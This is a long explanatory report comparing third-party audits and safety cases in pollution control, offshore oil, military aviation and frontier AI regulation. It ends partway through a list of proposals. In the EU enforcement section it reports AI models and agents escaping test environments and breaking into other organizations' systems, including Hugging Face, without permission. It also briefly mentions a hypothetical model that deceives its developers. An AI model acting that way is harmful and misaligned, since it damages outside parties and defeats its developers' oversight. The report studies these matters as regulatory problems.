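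Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories and made four changes there:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
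4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some of the other factories, which kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

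Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly five in 100. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few factories with very high pollution. Capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although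 Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real.

This is unusually strong evidence, because the experiment measured both the auditors' honesty and the harm the audits were meant to reduce. But it tested the four changes as a package, so it does not show how much each one contributed, though two results give some indication. Reported pollution at factories under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too.

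The changes probably work best together. If a central fund pays the auditors but factories can still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody repeats their measurements, a factory can still offer a bribe.

The method is also easier to apply to pollution than to many safety judgments. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but nobody can measure whether a bank's management is sound or an AI developer's safety case is convincing. A second assessor would have to judge the same evidence, and a bonus for matching that judgment makes sense only if good assessors usually agree. If two competent teams cite the same faults only 8% of the time, the bonus would mostly reward luck. It might also encourage assessors to guess what a colleague would write and leave out faults that only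 they had noticed.

### Where inspectors choose to look

The auditors' freedom to decide what to report did a lot of harm when factories paid them. In a second experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers studied government inspectors' freedom to decide which factories to visit (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at a random group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

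Factories assigned extra visits were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards, Duflo and colleagues reported in a 2014 version of their paper. But compliance improved only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times.

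Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a simulation using the experimental data, so it depends on the model's assumptions, but it still supports the Robens committee's argument that inspectors should choose their targets. The regulator achieved this with poor information about pollution, and the researchers expected better monitoring to reduce emissions further.

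Until 1990, American nursing-home inspectors faced a similar restriction and had to choose at random which residents to study. Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw inspectors cheat by adding residents who looked neglected, and argued that following such leads was the best way to find serious problems. Some also cheated to save time, for instance by adding a resident they had already interviewed over lunch.

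Random visits are still useful as the kind of spot check the Robens committee proposed, because they show how much inspectors miss when they choose where to visit.

### Four routes to capture

The four routes to capture call for different remedies, and the evidence for those remedies varies a great deal.

An assessor who needs the firm's repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as the British cladding certifier did. The Gujarat package is the best-tested remedy. But the experiment lasted two years, and the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so it does not show whether a government would keep funding such a system once factories or auditors lobbied against it. The older rule requiring auditors to change factories after three years had not stopped false reports, presumably because the next auditor also needed customers.

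**Career prospects.** A common proposal is a cooling-off period, which bars officials from working for a firm for a year or two after assessing it. None of these studies tested one. It might reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it could make the job less attractive to skilled people, and the bank study suggests that skilled examiners are stricter. A regulator could apply the rule first to examiners at some banks, then compare their ratings and resignation rates with those of examiners not yet under the rule.

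An assessor who sees only what the firm provides can be honest and still be misled. German bank supervisors, for example, did not see the interest rates that suggested loans were riskier than banks reported. The obvious remedy is for assessors to collect some evidence themselves, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment combined these measurements with other changes, so it did not test this remedy alone. The prediction that better monitoring would reduce pollution comes from a model.

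Assessors may come to share the firm's outlook, even when they expect nothing in return. Psychologists have argued that auditors who are closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. The Gujarat auditors' reports changed a great deal when their incentives changed, so at least in that case outlook was not the main obstacle. State bank supervisors who worry about local jobs may be a better example, and changing how they are paid might not make them stricter.

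Bringing in an outsider may help more. American banks provide a partial test, because state and federal supervisors used to examine many state-chartered banks together, then began taking turns to reduce the burden on them. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones that had only a federal supervisor throughout. After the change, the state-chartered banks received better ratings relative to the comparison group and reported fewer bad loans. An outsider who comes every other time therefore seems to be a less strict check than one who comes every time. The comparison does not show how much an occasional outsider adds where there was none before.

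## Safety cases in older industries: do written arguments find flaws or hide them?

In some industries, assessors mainly judge a safety case, the firm's own written argument that its system is safe enough. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965 and later extended them to offshore platforms and military aircraft. Supporters believe that having to write the argument makes a firm look for flaws it would otherwise miss, while critics believe the firm looks for reasons to call the system safe instead.

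### How to build a safety case, and how one can break

People who write a safety case break its top claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. They also state where and when the claim applies, list their assumptions, and answer the objections they know about, which engineers sometimes call defeaters. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

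In 2001 EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, studied whether one safety case could cover all its members' airspace. In one version, the argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. The table shows that argument for two regions, with invented details.

| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The airspace is safe, because aircraft always stay five miles apart or 1,000 feet apart in height |
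| Scope | Two neighboring regions, North and South, at current levels of traffic |
| Sub-claims | Controllers in North keep the aircraft in North apart; controllers in South keep the aircraft in South apart |
| Evidence | A year of radar records from each region, with no two aircraft too close |
| Stated assumption | Pilots follow controllers' instructions |
| Known objection | The radar could fail |
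| Answer | Each region has a second radar, which took over in every test |

Now suppose an aircraft flies from North into South at 33,000 feet while another flies at the same height just inside South. North's controller watches only the aircraft in North, and South's controller does not yet know about the new arrival. The two aircraft pass two miles apart. Each region's records compare only aircraft inside that region, so they still show no breach.

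The argument assumes, without stating it, that controllers hand aircraft over safely at the border. More evidence of the same kind would not expose the problem. The writers would need to add a sub-claim about handovers, supported by radar records that cover both sides of the border. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined the real study in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, and two reviewers independently found the same gap.

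Most safety cases have a similar weak point. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* describes the usual reasoning, which is that the engineers searched adequately for hazards and controlled every hazard they found, so they have controlled all the hazards. A single accident from a hazard they did not find would refute the conclusion. Some researchers want to write safety cases in formal logic so that a computer can check each step. But a computer can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, so someone still has to judge whether the search was adequate.

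### What assessors found offshore

After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation and made it illegal to operate without an accepted one after November 1995. The best direct evidence that this process finds flaws comes from the regulator's files. By March 1995, assessors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before HSE would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

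Some of these notes led to physical changes. The owner of one floating drilling rig had not shown that workers could reach the aft lifeboats during a fire, and agreed to protect the route from heat. The operator of a floating production platform replaced six mooring lines. Another rig's owner could not show that the risks were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

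The companies had already written their safety cases when the assessors found these problems, so writing the argument had not been enough to fix them, though it did give the assessors something to challenge. But two of HSE's 12 examples of major changes involved equipment that failed to meet existing British standards, and an inspector with a checklist could also have found those two. HSE's figures also leave out any flaws its assessors missed.

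HSE then compared the risks that companies had calculated for 13 installations before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, while the estimates for the other ten installations fell by a little over half. The companies making these predictions needed HSE to accept their safety cases. HSE also noted that some of the work on the old platforms was being done because of commercial plans.

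### Fewer serious leaks, for several possible reasons

Later records count actual leaks of oil and gas, which can start a fire like the one on Piper Alpha. The first five rows below are HSE figures reported in WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*. The last two are provisional counts from *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), published by OEUK, the industry's trade body.

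| Period | Major leaks | Significant leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 13 | 139 |
| 1998/99 | 15 | 134 |
| 1999/2000 | 12 | 127 |
| 2000/01 | 8 | 117 |
| 2001/02 | 4 | 109 |
| 2024 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 |

OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major leak. The run ended with one in the first quarter of 2026, according to OEUK's *Quarterly HCR 2026 Q1* (2026).

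This is a large improvement, but the figures cannot show how much of it came from safety cases. They start in October 1992, a month before the government made the safety case regulations, so there is no comparable record from the old regime. They are also raw counts, not adjusted for how many installations were operating or how much oil and gas they handled.

The definitions have changed too, and so did the reporting rules in 2014 and 2015. HSE (2025) told a meeting that some significant gas leaks in 2024 had received a lower rating because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate. Reported minor leaks nearly doubled from 66 in 1997/98 to 128 in 2001/02, perhaps because companies became more willing to report them.

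Other reforms happened at the same time. In 1989 the government ordered companies to fit emergency valves to pipelines, and in 1995 it introduced new rules on fire and explosion. Companies also automated more of the work and had fewer people offshore. When researchers surveyed 21 companies for HSE's evaluation, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, which had recommended both safety cases and other reforms.

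Major disasters are too rare to settle the question. Suppose the old rules would have led to one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha every 30 years on average. Even if safety cases made no difference, there would be a 37% chance of going 30 years without such a disaster.

### Nimrod: an argument that began with the answer

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, explained that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaked fuel. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, had led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

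The Nimrod already had a safety case, written by the aerospace company BAE Systems with a team from the Ministry of Defence. Another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The review called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork to complete. Extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* show that the review also found problems with a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases.

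The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were real evidence of safety, but mainly for the conditions of those years. By the early 2000s the aircraft were old, increasingly hard to maintain and flying more missions. In *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave said that people had not treated fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as warnings because they had come to accept them as normal. Someone trying to show that the Nimrod was dangerous would have started with those leaks and looked for anything nearby hot enough to ignite the fuel.

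Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. That is plausible, since the dangers were already present in the aircraft, but investigators who know how an accident happened can easily overestimate how obvious the cause was beforehand. Nimrod shows that a large budget and a nominally independent adviser are not enough to make a safety case work. We can't infer from it how often safety cases fail, because investigators examined this one so closely only after a crash.

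### Does a duty to argue for safety make people look for the wrong evidence?

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, made two main criticisms of safety cases. The first is that the people who write them are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to argue that an aircraft is safe may choose tests it expects the aircraft to pass and explain away worrying results, even if everyone on it is honest. The second is that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work.

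In a message to an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because engineers follow it and do not choose which information to give the regulator. A fixed process makes it harder for a firm to leave out bad results, but whoever designed the process could have been biased or mistaken, as England's Class 0 fire rating showed.

Leveson also worries about wasted effort. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safer. By the end of 1995, offshore companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the safety case regulations, including improvements to their installations. Some managers complained of too much bureaucracy.

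The strongest reply to the charge of bias is that someone else should challenge the argument. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* gives this as the reason Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. Wilkinson was not neutral, having helped develop the British offshore regime at HSE, but HSE's 588 notes support the point. Nimrod also had an outside adviser, so outside review is probably not enough unless reviewers have the incentives, skill and influence that SR 11-7 called for in bank validators.

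Defenders also want writers to search explicitly for evidence against their own claims. This helps only if the search could have found something. "We found no fuel leaks" is good evidence if engineers inspected every place where fuel could escape, but poor evidence if they only read old reports. Writers may also list objections that are easy to answer. A separate team assigned to find the strongest objections would be less likely to do that, though defenders have little data on how much such a team helps.

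Another safeguard is to keep the safety case up to date. British military contractors must do this throughout their contract, using data from the system in service to check whether the argument still holds. In the airspace example, the controllers would have to review the argument if traffic grew beyond the level it covered, or if two aircraft came too close at the border. But a firm can neglect this work once it has permission to operate. Engineers call a safety case "shelf-ware" if nobody reads it after approval.

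Defenders of safety cases largely agree with Leveson that their value is unproven. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins admit in *Safety Cases* that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor", and accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers only write a safety case at the end of a project. They point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives. Money spent on a safety case could have paid for inspections or better equipment.

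Each side has also made claims that go beyond the evidence. Leveson wrote that offshore oil and some other industries had "much higher accident rates" after adopting safety cases and similar approaches. Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim. Wilkinson's own main evidence of benefit was a 2003 literature review of "perceived" advantages and disadvantages. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve hazard identification, but people who have spent years writing a safety case may overestimate how much it helped.

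### Two reviewers, different flaws

Independent challenge can remedy confirmation bias only if reviewers can find bad reasoning. In a study by Greenwell and colleagues, two members of the team independently read three real safety cases, or the parts that set out the argument, and marked every fallacy they found. Neither was an expert in the technology, and they judged only the reasoning.

Two reviewers looked for fallacies in a safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft. One marked 15 and the other marked 18, but only four were the same. They differed partly because the argument repeatedly used evidence that did not support its claim, and one reviewer stopped marking this error after the first few times. Excluding that type of fallacy, the reviewers marked ten and three, and had none in common.

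The two reviewers agreed more about the airspace study. One found ten fallacies, and the other found eight, including four (40%) of those ten. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the fallacies in the argument, there were about 20, and the two reviewers missed about six. The true number could easily be higher, because both reviewers would tend to notice the most obvious errors. In the third safety case, for a radioactive waste store in Switzerland, one reviewer found two fallacies and the other found none.

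The study suggests that a second reader can find errors the first missed, and that a case can pass one review with many errors still in it. It cannot establish how reliable reviewers are in general because it had only two. Nobody had planted the errors, so the true number is unknown.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacies in safety arguments. Some participants would use a list of 33 common types. No published experiment seems to have planted known flaws in full safety cases and counted how many the reviewers found. Such an experiment should include missing hazards as well as bad logic. A reviewer with a list of fallacies might notice the missing handover in the airspace argument, but probably could not tell that an aircraft has a hot pipe next to a fuel leak.

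### What AI researchers borrowed and what they left out

AI researchers have taken up safety cases partly because older industries use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of this work adopts the form of a safety case but leaves out important parts of the practice behind it.

They argue that the main omission is safety work during development. Many AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model and conclude that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft maker also tests its engines against hazards such as bird strikes, but relies on safety decisions that engineers made throughout the design. For an AI model, the equivalent might include removing information about weapons from the training data, recording why the developer chose a particular training method, and monitoring the model until the developer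 retires it.

Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis too narrow. Engineers normally list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, reduce the risks, and record who accepted what remained. Some AI work instead starts with a threshold for catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It is then unclear what to do about a known fault, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal, when nobody can yet tell whether the harm would reach the threshold.

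Some AI safety cases also lack an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Suppose a model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test. To conclude that it cannot help a real attacker, the developer has to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers brought out the model's full abilities, and that users will not have better tools than the testers had. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the test results are accurate.

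This last criticism is the most convincing, because it applies whatever the technology. The criticism about development is fair to much of the work but less so to Buhl and colleagues, who used release as their main example but said that safety cases could also inform decisions about training. They also said that some industries start writing safety cases before development and update them throughout a system's life. Their sample case requires a new safety case once the model's abilities improve beyond a set margin. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss the system's whole life, though only briefly.

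The comparison with aircraft is also limited because engineers can often trace an aircraft's behavior to parts they designed, while AI developers train a model and then have to find out what it can do. Safety cases for AI will probably have to rely more on tests, at least until developers understand their models better. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older quantitative methods may not work on such systems. But developers still make choices during training, and a safety case started afterward cannot influence those choices.

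A bigger problem for their argument is that nobody has shown the older practice works well. Habli, one of the three, had earlier co-written the paper that called the evidence for safety cases poor. So if an AI safety case leaves out part of the older practice, that is a reason to ask what the part was for, but it doesn't prove that the AI version is worse.

Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" has the same weakness. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Haddon-Cave proposed the name after Nimrod to keep attention on risk, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point tells us whether a second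 document by a hostile author would expose more flaws.

Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case, which covers development, release and later monitoring for two hazards: a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers could plant the same flaws in a case like this and in one that covers only release, then count how many flaws reviewers find in each.

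## What laws and company policies require of frontier AI safety cases

The European Union and California already expect developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they manage severe risks, and New York will too from January 2027. None of the three requires a document called a safety case. The EU's version comes closest, because it calls for the developer to argue that each model's risks are acceptable. In all three places, the law is fairly exact about what a developer must write and when, but much less so about how safe the model has to be.

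### Europe: four broad duties and a more detailed Code

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

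The duties are mostly principle-based. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the four in Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act sets no minimum test score for a model and no maximum probability of disaster. It requires an "adequate level" of security protection, much as New Zealand's building code requires "adequate resistance" to rain.

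A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail and works rather like a deemed-to-satisfy solution. According to CSET, regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. Other developers have to prove compliance another way, which is likely to be more work.

Under the Code, a developer writes a Framework, which describes its general method for managing risk, and a Model Report, which shows how it applied that method to one model. The developer must decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and then keep the model's risks below them, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. So the developer sets its own risk tiers, but the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires them to be measurable, to refer to what the model can do, and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

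Two companies could still choose very different measurable tiers. One might set its top tier for hacking at a model that can break into a small company's network without help, and another at a model that can break into a well-defended bank. The *Safety and Security Chapter* adds that assessment and mitigation should be "proportionate to the risks", which again leaves the company to decide what is proportionate and defend that decision.

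The Model Report contains much of what a safety case would. The developer must justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The law firm BCLP notes that the developer must give the report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. But the developer does not need the AI Office's approval. Lord Cullen insisted on formal acceptance for offshore oil platforms. The Code is closer to the American rules on meat plants, which let a plant start work before anyone has approved its plans.

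The Code also asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own evaluations. A developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and could not find a suitable evaluator. The first exception depends on the developer's own comparison of the two models, at least until the AI Office questions it. The developer also appoints the evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

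According to BCLP, incident reports are due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### The Commission's first cases

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

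The first enforcement cases may concern accidents during testing. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI has disclosed similar problems. By October the AI Office was looking into both companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December. They would cover agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

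Some lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this conduct, because it exempts research and testing that a company does before releasing a model. If they are right, a developer could write an excellent Model Report and still have no duty under the Act for what the model did in the laboratory before release. Feakins and colleagues criticized AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a model, and the Act would have the same gap. The Commission has not yet published a decision on whether any company's Model Report was good enough, so nobody knows how strictly it will judge them.

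### California: publish a promise and keep it

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how they approach a list of topics, including national and international standards, the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the use of outside assessors.

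The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But it doesn't specify how likely such an incident must be before a company has to act, and it sets no level of risk at which releasing a model becomes illegal. A company must explain how it uses outside assessors, but one that seldom uses them could comply by saying so.

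Large developers must also review the framework every year and report catastrophic risk assessments to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The state's emergency services office receives these reports. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The Attorney General can also act against a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it exposes developers to more legal risk for precise promises than for vague ones. Suppose one company promises to give outside testers 30 days with each new model, and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both give testers ten days, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. The first company's lawyers would probably advise it to rewrite its promise for future models, which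 it can do as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York: a similar law with a rule-writer

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law. Davis Polk notes that both laws require developers to publish frameworks that explain their approach to thresholds for "catastrophic risk".

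The original act covered developers based on how much computing power they used in training. The amended act still uses computing power to define a frontier model, but the heavier duties now apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. California uses the same figure. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A well-funded new company with an extremely capable model and few customers would be exempt from most of the duties in both states.

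New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These deadlines are easy to check, but the company must first judge whether an event counts as an incident. If an AI agent breaks into another firm's server during a test and nobody gets hurt, the answer may differ between New York, California and the EU.

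Earlier drafts of the New York law required third-party audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but neither state now requires outsiders to check a developer's claims. New York's final act also lowered the proposed maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

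However, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules under the state's act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In California, officials can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York's arrangement is closer to what Schuett and colleagues recommended, a regulator that can turn principles into rules as it learns. The office has not yet written any rules. The developers it oversees will fund it through a charge. State bank supervisors in the United States also depend on fees, but AI developers cannot change supervisors under New York's act, as banks can by changing their charters.

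### What the developers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy before any of these laws existed. Under each policy, the company names some dangerous capabilities, tests for them and adds safeguards when a model reaches a certain level.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It describes a "High" and a "Critical" level for each in words, for example by whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this version as setting stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice.

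The previous version came closer to setting a fixed ceiling. OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. The change may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI applied the old ceiling to the risk that remained after it added safeguards, and assessing that risk also took judgment. But people outside the company could at least ask which rating a model had received. A critic who welcomed much of the new version complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. A company could believe it has sufficiently minimized a risk whether it is 60% or 99% sure that its safeguards work.

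An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the California law and the EU Code. The new framework applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, which still covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Keeping the two documents separate may limit which promises a state can enforce, although OpenAI presents the new one as an explanation of its practices.

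The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, tied levels of capability to specific safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Of all the companies' policies, this came closest to setting a minimum requirement, though Anthropic still judged whether a model had reached the level.

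In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the scheme that matches capabilities with safeguards is now among the recommendations to the industry. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps this division and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

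The current policy relies more on explanation. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which describe the dangers its models pose and why it considers those dangers acceptable. The policy sets rules for what the reports contain, what Anthropic may redact, how it selects outside reviewers, and what those reviewers can see. The evaluation group METR reviewed part of one report in October 2026. Readers therefore learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they would from a list of safeguards, but they have fewer fixed criteria to check it against.

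**Google DeepMind.** The company's policy is the only one of the three that requires a document called a safety case before release. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before any model can be broadly deployed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. The company says on its website that it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, one reviewer called the update an improvement but found the governance section thin and wrote that the policy still relied on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

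All three companies can rewrite their policies, and often do. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is its fourth since May 2024, and Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Frequent changes make sense while the technology is moving this fast. But when changes are frequent, a company can change a threshold shortly before one of its models would cross it, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the company had learned something or just wanted to release the model.

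The table compares the main requirements with two other schemes, a White House accord and a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive.

| Requirement | Type | Who judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Principle | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code: Model Report before release | Fixed procedure; company sets the risk tiers | AI Office | Harder to show compliance with the Act |
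| California: publish and follow a framework | Fixed procedure; company chooses the content | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: report incidents within 72 hours (from 2027) | Prescriptive rule | New state office and Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Principle | OpenAI's leadership | None in the policy |
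| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Fixed procedure; company makes the argument | Anthropic, with some outside review | None in the policy |
| Google DeepMind: approved safety case | Fixed procedure; company makes the argument | Internal governance body | None in the policy |
| White House accord: controls and audits | Principle | Outside auditor and board committee | None |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Prescriptive rule with a loose trigger | Government | Not settled |

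### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any reported problems.

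Banks have a similar structure. On paper, the accord goes further than either state law because it includes an outside auditor, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to develop standards together and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### Amodei's five principles

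Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued two months later that self-policing was not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but calls for a law that would slow development down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five elements:

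1. A company would assess the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable".
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
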